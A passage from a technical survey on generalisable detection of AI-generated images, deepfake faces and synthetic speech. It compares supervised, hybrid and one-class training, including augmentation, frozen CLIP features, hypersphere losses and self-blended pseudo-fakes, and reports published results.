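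The detector often learns a shortcut, a feature that separates the training classes well but doesn't carry over to forgeries made by other methods. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes this as the usual outcome in deepfake detection.

Detectors can learn shortcuts that have nothing to do with forging. In GenImage, the real photographs are compressed JPEG files and the generated images are uncompressed. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) describes two tests of whether detectors trained on GenImage had learned this difference. In the first, compressing generated images made the detectors more likely to call them real, but this might have been because compression destroyed the generators' traces. The second test therefore used real photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. The more heavily these were compressed, the more often the detectors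 correctly called them real. The mismatch can also mislead testers. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) discusses a case in which heavy compression seemed to help a detector that had no training, and traces this absurd result to the same difference in file format.

Low-resolution training forgeries can cause a similar problem. Niu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images*, found that detectors trained on images from BigGAN, an older generator, performed poorly on images from other generators. They attribute this to BigGAN's low resolution of 128 by 128 pixels, which makes its images too easy to separate from real ones.

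One precaution is to match the genuine and forged examples so that they differ as little as possible apart from the forgery. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025), which covers 14 collections of deepfake videos, concludes that training needs pairs of a real video and a fake made from it. However, matching removes only the differences that the builder can control, and the marks left by the particular generator remain.

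### Changing the training images at random

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 2019 experiment made supervised training look promising for detecting images from unseen generators, and later work still builds on it. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, they trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN, then tested it on 11 generators, including ProGAN itself.

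Their main remedy for shortcuts was augmentation, or randomly altering the training images. They blurred each image with a probability of 50% and, separately, compressed it as a JPEG with a probability of 50%. Because they did this to real and fake images alike, compression and sharpness became poor indicators of whether an image was fake. Blurring also removed fine detail from some images, so the classifier had to find coarser traces that survive it.

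| Images under test | No augmentation | Blur and JPEG, 50% each | Blur and JPEG, 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| Face swaps | 98.2 | 66.3 | 89.0 |
| Super-resolution (SAN) | 93.6 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| Mean over all 11 generators | 90.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

*Average precision in percent, from Wang and colleagues; chance is 50.*

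The 50% setting raised the mean by less than one point, because large losses on some generators largely offset large gains on others. SAN sharpens existing photographs, so its traces are all in the fine detail that blurring removes. Choosing an augmentation therefore means guessing which traces future forgeries will leave.

Variety in the training images also helped. The mean rose from 81.3 with 2 kinds of object, such as cats or churches, to 91.4 with 16 kinds. Using all 20 brought no further gain. Cutting the number of images while keeping all 20 kinds lowered the mean much less than cutting the number of kinds.

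Without retraining, the detector reached an average precision of 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which appeared after the original experiments. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that a detector trained on existing generators can work on future ones if they have similar building blocks. This condition soon became important because diffusion models replaced the older designs.

### A simple classifier on frozen embeddings

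Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, tested the ProGAN-trained detector on the newer generators. It recognised more than 98% of real images but caught only 3% of the fakes from a latent diffusion model, which denoises a compressed version of the image. Even on GauGAN, where its average precision was 98%, it caught only 59% of fakes at its usual threshold.

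Ojha and colleagues then plotted the detector's embeddings. ProGAN's fakes formed a tight cluster, while the real photographs and the diffusion fakes were mixed together in a looser one. They call the real class a "sink" for anything without ProGAN's marks, and suggest that a network can learn one fake pattern more easily than all the ways an image can be real.

Their remedy was to stop the forgeries from shaping the embedding at all. They passed each image through CLIP with its weights frozen and obtained an embedding $\phi(x)$ of 768 numbers. They tried two simple classifiers on these embeddings. The nearest-neighbour version stores the embeddings of the ProGAN fakes and their matching real images, then gives a new image the label of the stored one closest to it (or takes a vote among several). The linear version learns one weight for each of the 768 numbers and a constant:

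$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\phi(x)+b)}}$$

Training can still favour a misleading feature, but it can't rebuild the embedding around that feature or erase the others.

On unseen diffusion models and an open version of DALL-E, both classifiers averaged 82% to 84% accuracy, against 53% to 58% for the older detectors, which were built by training a whole network. A gap remained even when Ojha and colleagues chose an older detector's threshold separately on each test set. Over all 19 test sets, that detector averaged 76.3%, against 84.3% for the best nearest-neighbour version.

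Freezing the network's weights mattered more than choosing CLIP. Letting training alter CLIP's weights lowered accuracy over the 19 sets to 60.6%, slightly worse than the older network's 64.7%. But the choice of network still mattered, since frozen networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled photographs, did poorly.

These numbers are history as well. On a later test with 21 newer generators, the frozen-CLIP detector's accuracy was 54%, close to chance.

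### Training on thousands of generators

Park and Owens (2024) ran that later test in *Community Forensics*. They argue that detectors fail on new generators largely because their training data covers too few old ones. They downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and made about 400 images with each. They added images from 19 other generators of varied design for training and set aside 21 more generators for testing. The collection has 2.7 million generated images from 4,803 generators.

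| Training data | Generators in training | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN images, whole network trained | 1 | 0.537 | 51.3% |
| ProGAN images, frozen CLIP | 1 | 0.592 | 54.0% |
| RED140 | 140 | 0.764 | 56.2% |
| GenImage | 8 | 0.912 | 81.8% |
| Community Forensics | about 4,780 | 0.987 | 89.2% |

*Results on the 21 held-out generators, from Park and Owens.*

The number of generators alone can't explain this ranking, since GenImage ranks above RED140 despite having 8 generators to RED140's 140. GenImage has ten times as many generated images as RED140.

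In a more controlled experiment, Park and Owens trained detectors on images from 3 to 3,333 generators while keeping the total at 100,000 images, and repeated each setting with ten random selections. Performance rose steadily up to about 1,000 generators, then began to flatten. All the training generators were latent diffusion models, but the largest gains came on other designs, such as GANs (the family that includes ProGAN and StyleGAN).

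The loss function may explain this result. A mark peculiar to one generator helps identify a third of the training fakes when there are three generators, but only 0.03% when there are 3,333. Each of the 3,333 also supplies only a few dozen images from which to learn its mark. Learning a trace that most of them share reduces the loss far more. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not identify the traces that the detectors used.

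Many of the thousands of downloaded generators are adaptations of Stable Diffusion, so they are not all independent attack types, and some of the held-out generators are closely related to them. When Park and Owens trained a detector on only the 19 varied generators, it did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on the 4,763 downloaded ones, with fewer than half as many training images. Training on both sets worked better still. Someone building a detector on a limited budget might therefore do better to look for new designs than to collect more versions of a familiar one.

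Two earlier recommendations did not help at this scale. Freezing the pretrained network consistently made results worse, and matching fakes to the real collections that inspired them made little difference. A plausible reason is that both methods keep a detector from overfitting to the quirks of a small training set, which is less of a risk when the training data is varied.

Variety has a similar effect in speech. Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, built a pool of 40,000 fake clips from each of 16 synthesisers and tested detectors on ten outside collections. Training on 2,500 clips from each synthesiser, 40,000 in all, gave the best overall results. In a separate experiment with many merged datasets, they kept at most 500 clips for each combination of source recordings and synthesiser. This cut the training data from 6,400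 hours to 200 and lowered the average equal error rate from 3.29% to 2.77%.

They also found that different kinds of variety in the training data improve different measures. Adding synthesisers strongly improved accuracy at the fixed 50% cutoff but affected the equal error rate less consistently. Adding sources of genuine speech lowered the equal error rate but sometimes hurt accuracy. Park and Owens saw a related pattern in images, where a detector trained on 1,000 generators beat one trained on 10 popular ones by a wider margin in accuracy than in average precision. Training on more forgeries thus seems to help partly by placing the threshold better, and recalibrating on recent inputs might achieve some of that with less effort.

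*Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average error in detecting deepfake faces falls predictably as training includes more forgery methods. Its dataset, ScaleDF, has 5.8 million real images from 51 datasets and 8.8 million fakes from 102 methods. The error follows a power law, roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ for $N$ methods. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, for example, each doubling of $N$ would cut the error by 19%, and halving the error would take about ten times as many methods. A builder can use such a curve to estimate how much adding methods would reduce the error, as long as future forgeries resemble the ones in the test.

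### Getting more from a few forgeries

Some detectors from 2026 are trained on one generator's images in ways meant to keep them from relying on that generator's marks. Niu and colleagues fine-tune CLIP on images with the most detailed areas blacked out. To find these areas, they cut each image into square patches, add up the absolute differences between adjacent pixels in each patch, and select the patches with the highest totals. They reason that these patches contain most of the marks peculiar to one generator. At test time the detector receives the whole image.

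With 800 training images from one part of GenImage (real photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes), the method averaged 98.2% accuracy over eight generators. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85.8%, and the frozen-CLIP method 88.8%. When trained on ProGAN and tested on the 19 sets from Ojha and colleagues, the new method scored 94.6%. Hiding the *least* detailed patches instead lowered its GenImage accuracy to 87.8%, which supports the idea that detailed areas encourage overfitting. More training images eventually made the detector worse, and Niu and colleagues think it was again relying on generator-specific marks.

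The method is described as detecting departures from real images, and heat maps show it responding mainly to real photographs. It still needs labelled fakes for training, so it is not a one-class method. It is also fragile, since its accuracy on GenImage fell to 89.2% with JPEG compression and to 79.1% with added noise.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, use known forgeries for even less. They blur an image and compare its embedding with that of the original, much as WaRPAD does with fine detail. But they make the comparison at an intermediate layer $\ell$ of frozen CLIP instead of at its output:

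$$S_\ell(x) = \cos\bigl(\phi_\ell(x),\ \phi_\ell(\text{blur}(x))\bigr)$$

A low similarity marks the image as generated. The last layers discard detail that is irrelevant to an image's caption, and some of that detail may distinguish real images from fakes. The choice of layer relies on labelled images from GenImage, and layer 13 gave the highest AUC.

The same layer gave an AUC of 0.930 on GenImage's test images and 0.891 on a smaller edition of Community Forensics that still covers all 4,803 generators. On the Community Forensics images, the best fully trained competing method scored 0.847 and the best training-free one scored 0.638. The layer's performance depends heavily on the type of disturbance, though, and replacing the blur with a common kind of random pixel noise lowered its score there from 0.891 to 0.718.

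Pilavcı and colleagues remove generator-specific patterns before the classifier sees the image. They subtract a smoothed copy $F(I)$ from the image $I$, which leaves a noise residual $R = I - F(I)$ that contains little of the picture's content. They then cut the residual into overlapping patches and calculate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how strongly each pair of positions in a patch varies together. Multiplying the patches by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ "whitens" them, so that every position has the same variance and no two are correlated.

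For two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, whitening replaces $a$ with about $1.49a - 0.75b$. This weakens what the neighbours have in common and amplifies the difference between them. The method reshapes the central column of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ into a 32-by-32 filter and applies it across the residual. Each image gets its own filter, so the method removes local correlations without anyone knowing which generator produced them.

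One study trained the same network on each of nine generators, using 600 real and 600 fake images, and tested it on the other eight. Over 20 repetitions, using plain residuals instead of the original pixels raised average accuracy on unseen generators by 3.7 percentage points, and using whitened residuals raised it by 12.6. All the real photographs came from one collection, so the gains show better detection on new generators, not robustness to domain shift.

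Whitening worked poorly for Adobe's Firefly and for Glide, an early OpenAI diffusion model. After whitening, most generators had similar noise statistics, but these two differed from the rest. The method therefore helps when generators share noise statistics beneath their individual patterns.

### Can variety replace foresight?

Critics of supervised training object that adding generators to the training set only widens the range of forgeries a detector recognizes, so it still labels an unfamiliar forgery outside that range as genuine by default.

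Supporters reply that a builder doesn't need to predict the next generator if the known ones are varied enough to reveal what generators have in common. The best evidence is that detection of GAN images improved in Park and Owens's controlled experiment, even though the training fakes came only from latent diffusion models. A detector that had only memorised the marks of individual models should not have improved on a different design. But the gains flattened beyond 1,000 generators, because more examples of one family eventually add little. Park and Owens also say that error rates remain too high for many critical uses.

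The number of fakes is a poor measure of their variety. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that AUC on public deepfake benchmarks fell by about 4.9% after about 14 million ScaleDF samples were added to 2.3 million training samples of forged faces. The paper attributes success to the data's balance and quality, and to how well its parts complement one another.

Some of the useful variety may also come from the genuine samples. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) uses 25,000 real images from ScaleDF but none of its deepfakes, and trains a detector on artificial fakes made by blending real faces. The detector reached a mean AUC of 0.913 on outside datasets and beat leading methods trained on FaceForensics++, an older set of manipulated videos. This shows that a builder can train a competitive two-class detector without collecting any actual deepfakes. It doesn't show that ScaleDF's 102 forgery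 methods are useless, because the competing detectors had been trained on only a few methods.

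## The case for combining a tight model of the genuine with some forgeries

Supervised training uses known forgeries both to learn which features matter and to set the boundary between genuine and forged. Supporters of hybrid training use them only to learn the features, then draw the boundary around the genuine samples. Any sample outside that boundary counts as forged, however little it resembles the known forgeries.

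Combining the two approaches can help the invented authenticator with 1,000 measurements. Its known forgeries differ from genuine samples in one measurement, where they average 4 instead of 0. A hybrid builder uses the forgeries to find that measurement and then accepts only values between −2 and 2. This rule rejects about 5% of genuine samples and catches about 98% of the known forgeries. It also catches a new kind of forgery that averages −6 on that measurement, which a two-class rule would rate as almost certainly genuine. But it can't detect a forgery that differs from genuine samples only in the other 999 measurements.

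### From a half-space to a sphere

The last layer of an ordinary classifier splits the embedding space with a flat surface and treats everything on one side as genuine. That side is a half-space with no outer limit, so an unfamiliar forgery can land deep inside it, far from every genuine sample. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, replace the flat surface with a sphere. Their hypersphere classifier computes the probability that an input is genuine as

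$$q(x)=e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

The probability is 1 when the embedding $\phi(x)$ is at the origin, and it falls at the same rate in every direction, reaching 50% at a distance of 0.83. Using $q(x)$ in the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{x\ \text{genuine}}\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2\;-\sum_{x\ \text{forged}}\log\bigl(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}\bigr)$$

Each genuine sample adds its squared distance from the origin to the loss, so training pulls genuine samples towards the origin. A forgery adds 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 but only 0.05 at 3. Training therefore pushes forgeries away from the origin, in any direction, and has little effect on them once they are far away.

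Without forgeries, the second sum disappears, leaving Deep SVDD with its centre at the origin, apart from the penalty on large weights. Forgeries also protect against the collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD, because a network that gives every input the same embedding can't make both sums small. But the accepted region is bounded only in the embedding space, so a new forgery can still end up near the origin if the network has discarded the features that distinguish it from genuine samples.

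Deep SAD, an earlier method, adds labelled samples to Deep SVDD more directly. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, start with $n$ unlabelled samples $x_i$, which they assume are mostly genuine, and add $m$ labelled ones $\tilde{x}_j$:

$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\lVert\phi(\tilde x_j;W)-c\rVert^2\bigr)^{\tilde y_j}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\lVert W_\ell\rVert_F^2$$

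The label $\tilde y_j$ is $+1$ for a genuine sample and $-1$ for an anomaly, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the labelled samples. For an anomaly, the exponent $-1$ inverts the squared distance, so a squared distance of 0.1 counts as 10, and one of 10 counts as 0.1. When the squared distance was subtracted instead, the loss had no lower limit and training diverged. With no labelled samples, the middle term is zero and the formula reduces to Deep SVDD.

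"Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection" tested its method, Deep SAD, on three collections of small images with ten classes each. One class served as normal and the other nine as anomalies, but the training data included only one kind of anomaly, leaving eight new ones for the test. Deep SAD did best on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of subjects such as ships and cats. An ordinary classifier did poorly on the new anomalies when it had few labelled examples. With more kinds of anomaly in training, the classifier caught up on the two simpler collections but not on CIFAR-10.

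A builder with no forgeries can borrow images for the second sum, which is the idea of Outlier Exposure. For CIFAR-10, Liznerski and colleagues borrowed from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR-10. Deep SVDD without borrowed images had a mean AUC of 0.648, and the hypersphere classifier with them had 0.959. But an ordinary classifier with the same borrowed images reached 0.961, so the sphere added nothing there. The hypersphere classifier had an advantage over the ordinary one only when the borrowed images were very few or not very informative.

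Web images are uninformative when the anomalies are subtle. On photographs of manufactured objects, some of them defective, the hypersphere classifier scored about 0.70 and the ordinary classifier 0.66, while a specialised method reached about 0.99. A good forgery is also a subtle anomaly, like a slightly damaged screw, so anyone building an authenticator needs examples much closer to genuine samples than random photographs are.

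### Two margins for synthetic speech

Speech researchers have real forgeries to train on. Zhang, Jiang and Duan (2020), in *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection*, argue that the usual loss treats fake speech too much like genuine speech. Ordinary softmax pulls genuine embeddings in one direction and fake ones in the opposite direction. AM-softmax, a refinement, tightens both clusters by the same amount. A tight cluster makes sense for genuine speech, but forcing fakes into one can overfit the network to the synthesisers in the training data.

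Their one-class softmax keeps a single direction, $w_0$, for genuine speech. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $w_0$ and the embedding of recording $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\Bigl[\sum_{i\ \text{genuine}}\log\bigl(1+e^{\alpha(m_0-\cos\theta_i)}\bigr)+\sum_{i\ \text{fake}}\log\bigl(1+e^{\alpha(\cos\theta_i-m_1)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The margin $m_0=0.9$ pulls genuine recordings to within about 26° of $w_0$, and $m_1=0.2$ pushes fakes beyond about 78°. The scale $\alpha=20$ makes the penalty rise steeply on the wrong side of each margin. A fake at 60° adds about 6 to the sum, one at 90° adds 0.02, and one at 180° adds almost nothing, so fakes can lie anywhere outside the 78° cone. The score is $\cos\theta$. Despite its name, the method learns from many more fakes than genuine recordings.

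The training data came from ASVspoof 2019, an earlier round of the speech competition. It has 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 fakes made with six attacks, A01 to A06. Four of these attacks turn text into speech, and two convert one voice into another. The evaluation data has 7,355 genuine recordings and 63,882 fakes from thirteen attacks, A07 to A19. Eleven of these attacks are new, while A16 and A19 use algorithms from the training set but were trained on different data.

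| Loss | Known attacks (development set) | All evaluation attacks | A14 | A17 | A18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.35 | 4.69 | 4.98 | 23.48 | 0.20 |
| AM-softmax | 0.43 | 3.26 | 0.51 | 13.45 | 4.27 |
| One-class softmax | 0.20 | 2.19 | 0.69 | 9.22 | 0.90 |

*Equal error rates in percent, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The network and its input features were the same in all three rows, so the differences come from the loss. One-class softmax did better overall largely because of its results on A17 and A18. AM-softmax had a lower error than one-class softmax on seven of the thirteen attacks, and ordinary softmax did on five. One-class softmax seems to reduce the worst failures more than it improves detection in general, which may still be what a bank wants if attackers can choose their synthesiser.

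Zhang and colleagues also tried adding the tight boundary after training the embedding. They adapted an older method that learns embeddings by two-class training and then fits a one-class support vector machine to the embeddings of genuine samples. With their network, this method had an equal error rate of 4.44%, hardly better than ordinary softmax. A boundary around the genuine class apparently helps little if the embedding hasn't already made that class compact.

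### Teaching the features with easy attacks

Printed photographs and screen replays are cheap to make, whereas a custom silicone mask is expensive. George and Marcel (2020), in *Learning One Class Representations for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, therefore asked whether cheap attacks could teach a network enough about faces to stop the expensive ones. Their network takes four aligned images of each face: greyscale, depth, infrared and thermal. Its training combines ordinary cross-entropy, in equal proportion, with a loss based on the distance $D$ between an embedding and the centre of the genuine class:

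$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{genuine}}=\tfrac12D^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-D)^2$$

This loss pulls the embeddings of genuine faces towards a centre, which the system updates with each batch. It pushes attacks away only until they are at distance $m$ from the centre, so it never forces masks and photographs into one cluster. After training, George and Marcel freeze the network, fit a Gaussian mixture with five components to the genuine embeddings alone, and use its log-density as the score.

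In the hardest test, the network was trained on printed photographs and replays, then evaluated on masks, fake heads and other three-dimensional attacks. The threshold was set to reject 1% of the genuine faces in the development set.

| Detector | Known attacks, average error | New 3D attacks, false acceptance | New 3D attacks, false rejection | New 3D attacks, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
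| Texture features, Gaussian mixture on genuine faces | 24.7 | 70.8 | 1.9 | 36.4 |
| Four-channel network, cross-entropy only | 0.2 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| Same network, added loss and Gaussian mixture | 0.4 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 9.7 |

*Error rates in percent, from George and Marcel. The average error is the mean of the two error rates.*

The genuine-only detector in the top row did badly even on known attacks, while a two-class classifier using the same texture features had an average error of only 3.3% on them. Training on known attacks evidently helps a detector use its features well. The bottom row supports the other half of the hybrid argument, since training on cheap attacks with a tight genuine class cut false acceptance of expensive attacks by three quarters. Some of that drop may come from an effectively stricter threshold, because false rejections rose from 0% to 3.9%.

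The result also depends on the sensors, because a tight boundary can't recover information that the camera didn't record. Without the thermal image, the average error on new three-dimensional attacks rose from 9.7% to 23.1%. When George and Marcel trained on colour images from one database and tested on another, the new loss made little difference, and error rates were 32% to 42%.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *One-Class Knowledge Distillation for Spoofing Speech Detection*, separate the two jobs by giving them to different networks. A "teacher" learns from genuine and fake speech in the usual supervised way. A smaller "student", with 8 transformer layers in its speech encoder instead of 24, then learns to reproduce the teacher's embeddings on genuine speech only. If $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the two embeddings, training minimises

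$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{x\ \text{genuine}}\Bigl[1-\cos\bigl(T(x),S(x)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert T(x)-S(x)\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

The student is trained to match the teacher at four depths of the speech encoder and at the final stage. At test time, the score is the similarity between the two networks' embeddings, which should be high for genuine speech. On a fake, the teacher responds to features it learned from forgeries, but the student was not trained to reproduce that response, so the embeddings should differ. However, the loss does not enforce this difference, and a student that matched the teacher perfectly on every input could not detect any fakes.

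Both networks were trained on ASVspoof 2019 data. On that competition's evaluation set, the pair did slightly worse than the teacher alone, with an equal error rate of 0.39% rather than 0.22%, but it did better on two harder sets. The error rate fell from 2.85% to 2.27% on the 2021 deepfake set, which contains more than 100 synthesis methods, and from 10.48% to 7.68% on InTheWild, a collection of real and fake recordings from outside the laboratory. Both harder sets also change the recording conditions or compression, so the gains reflect better handling of domain shift as well as of new synthesisers.

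### Inventing forgeries near the genuine samples

A builder without suitable forgeries can make artificial ones. The cheapest kind is just a random point in the embedding space. An older method placed such points around the origin, much as the one-class support vector machine lets the origin stand in for a forgery. Baweja, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection*, object that this is too easy, because a photograph of a face looks almost the same as the face. They draw their "pseudo-negative" points from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred at

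$$\mu^*=0.8\,\mu_{\text{old}}+0.2\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{new}}$ is the mean embedding of the current batch of genuine faces and $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is that of the previous batch. A classifier then learns to separate the genuine embeddings from an equal number of these points. It may seem odd to put forgeries at the centre of the genuine class, but the embedding has 4,096 dimensions. A random point in so many dimensions almost always lies about 64 standard deviations from the centre ($\sqrt{4096}=64$), so the points form a shell around it.

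A second loss, $\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2$, pulls the genuine embeddings $f_i$ together. The network was first trained to recognise faces, which made it group pictures by person, and this loss removes that grouping.

On Replay-Attack, a dataset of photograph and video attacks, the method's average error was 20.7%, compared with 36.0% when the points were centred on the origin. Without the second loss, the error was 32.9%, so moving the points explains only a small part of the improvement. On three other datasets, the method's error ranged from 23% to 32%. These results are poor, especially because Baweja and colleagues used the threshold that gave the lowest error on the test data. Random points can enclose the genuine class, but they contain no information about how a printed face differs from a live one.

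### Blending real faces

Blended-face training puts that kind of information into the artificial forgeries. Many deepfake programs find the face in a picture, synthesise a new one and blend it into the original. Li, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection*, ignore the synthesis and look for the blend:

$$I=M\odot I_F+(1-M)\odot I_B$$

Here $I_F$ is the inserted face, $I_B$ the background picture, and $M$ a mask with values from 0 to 1 that sets the share of each at every pixel. The two pictures usually differ in sensor noise and compression, so these change across the seam. The "face X-ray" is a map of the seam,

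$$B=4M(1-M)$$

which is 1 where the pictures contribute equally and 0 where only one of them contributes. For a genuine photograph it is 0 everywhere. The training recipe uses only real faces:

1. Take a real face as the background and look for others with similarly placed eyes, nose and mouth. Pick one of the 100 closest at random.
2. Outline the face in the background picture, distort the outline at random and blur its edge to make the mask.
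3. Match the average colour of the inserted face to the background, blend the two and compute the map $B$.

A network learns to predict $B$ from the picture, and a small classifier turns the predicted map into a probability of forgery. On the four manipulation methods in FaceForensics++, this detector reached an AUC of 0.985 without training on any deepfakes. An ordinary classifier trained on one of the methods scored between 0.749 and 0.834 overall. The same classifier reached 0.959 when trained on the blends instead, so most of the improvement came from the training images rather than the map.

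Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, saw a weakness in the recipe. Two different people rarely match well, which can make the fakes too easy to spot and encourage shortcuts. They therefore blend a picture with itself:

1. Make two copies of one real picture. Randomly change the colour, brightness or sharpness of one of them.
2. Slightly resize and shift the copy that will supply the face.
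3. Build a mask from the facial outline, distort it, soften its edge and sometimes weaken it to as little as a quarter of its strength.
4. Blend the copies. Use the background copy, with any changes from step 1, as the matching genuine example, so that the changes alone don't reveal the fake.

They compared both kinds of blend using the same network, trained on real videos from FaceForensics++.

| Artificial forgeries | Celeb-DF v2 | DFD | DFDC | DFDC preview | FFIW |
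|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people blended | 0.694 | 0.975 | 0.666 | 0.687 | 0.857 |
| Two people, with extra colour and sharpness changes | 0.790 | 0.990 | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.831 |
| One picture blended with itself | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.724 | 0.862 | 0.848 |

*AUC on five deepfake datasets, from Shiohara and Yamasaki.*

These scores are out of date. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* tested the 2022 detector on 15 datasets released up to 2025 and found a mean AUC of 0.812. The same recipe did better with a newer network and a larger, more varied set of real faces, producing the 0.913 detector described earlier. The best competitor trained on actual deepfakes was close behind at 0.904. Developing the new detector still involved some deepfakes, because the final version was chosen by its AUC on a validation set that included 4,474 fake videos.

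Replacing a dataset's own deepfakes with self-blended images can even improve detection on other datasets. A network trained on the real videos and deepfakes in DeepSpeak v2, a recent talking-head dataset, had a mean AUC of 0.676 on other datasets. Replacing the deepfakes with self-blended images raised it to 0.900. The same replacement on FFIW raised the mean from 0.815 to 0.917. On FaceForensics++ it made little difference (0.888 before and 0.876 after), probably because the deepfakes there already contain many visible seams.

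### Artefacts the designer did not imagine

Critics object that an artificial forgery contains only the flaws its designer thought of. Shiohara and Yamasaki accept this premise and use it to study which flaws matter. When they left out the colour and sharpness changes, AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.707 on Celeb-DF but rose from 0.848 to 0.883 on FFIW. The most useful flaws to include therefore differ between datasets, and the designer must choose them before seeing the new forgeries.

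Forgeries without a seam are the clearest case. Li and colleagues warned in 2019 that their method might fail on wholly synthetic images, and Shiohara and Yamasaki measured an AUC of 0.691 on faces generated by StyleGAN. The 2026 detector scores 0.980 on Diff2Lip, which generates a face with a modern diffusion model but pastes it back into the frame. On LivePortrait, which animates a portrait without an explicit paste, it scores 0.550, barely above chance.

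Blended-face detectors are especially vulnerable to this problem because they adopt only half of the hybrid idea. They train on artificial forgeries that lie close to genuine faces, but their final layer usually draws a flat boundary, which leaves the genuine region with no outer limit. A strange face without a seam can therefore count as genuine by default. A spherical boundary might help, but only if the embedding kept some feature in which seamless fakes are unusual, and training on seams does not encourage that.

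Supporters can reply that training on real deepfakes doesn't solve the problem. The best of the detectors trained on FaceForensics++ scored 0.707 on LivePortrait. One of the strongest scored 0.239 on wholly synthetic faces from another dataset, ranking most fakes as more genuine than real photographs. The blended-face detector scored 0.715 on the same faces. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* suggests that detectors trained on real deepfakes also learn mainly to look for seams. Adding self-blended images to the training data with the label "real" cut a detector's mean AUC from 0.893 to 0.828. Adding them as fakes instead raised it to 0.911. A detector that relied on the marks of particular generators should have been much less affected, because self-blended images contain no such marks.

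Looking for seams also creates false alarms. The researchers cut out real faces, brightened them by 10% and pasted them back with a sharp edge. A leading detector separated these edited pictures from real ones with an AUC above 0.96, even though the researchers had brightened some of the real ones as a whole to match. They didn't use a generator, and an honest photo editor could make the same change.

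Designers can add more kinds of flaws to the training data. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) does this for video with sound, again starting from authentic recordings only. One of its techniques shifts the soundtrack slightly in time and blends it with the original, so that the sound no longer quite matches the lips. A detector trained on such mismatches can look for them even when the picture has no seam, but this helps only if the forged lip movements are imperfect.

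Builders can also combine artificial forgeries with real ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding FaceForensics++ deepfakes to the blends raised AUC on the DFDC preview from 0.712 to 0.809. FS-VFM, a detector trained on real deepfakes, is less sensitive to seams than the 2026 blended-face detector. Averaging the two detectors' outputs raised the mean over 15 datasets to 0.940. But on DeepSpeak v2, which includes LivePortrait, the pair did only slightly better than FS-VFM alone, scoring 0.812 against 0.804.

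## Whether genuine-only training avoids assumptions about forgeries

One-class training makes some assumptions about forgeries, although its supporters often say it makes none. If a detector may reject only 5% of genuine samples, any rule for choosing which inputs to reject will catch some forgeries better than others. The remaining dispute is over how much the rule assumes, and whether it is safer than assuming that new forgeries will resemble old ones.

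### The best test depends on the forgery

Let $p(x)$ be the density of genuine samples and $q(x)$ the density of one kind of forgery. If the builder knows both, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, gives the best possible test. Among all tests with the same false rejection rate, the one that catches the most forgeries rejects the inputs with the highest ratio

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

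El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare this rule to investing a fixed budget. The budget is the share of genuine samples the builder is willing to reject, say 5%. Rejecting an input that makes up 1% of genuine samples and 10% of forgeries uses one percentage point of the budget and catches 10% of forgeries. The builder should start with the inputs that catch the most forgeries per genuine sample rejected, and continue until the budget is used up. A one-class builder has to choose which inputs to reject without knowing how many forgeries each would catch.

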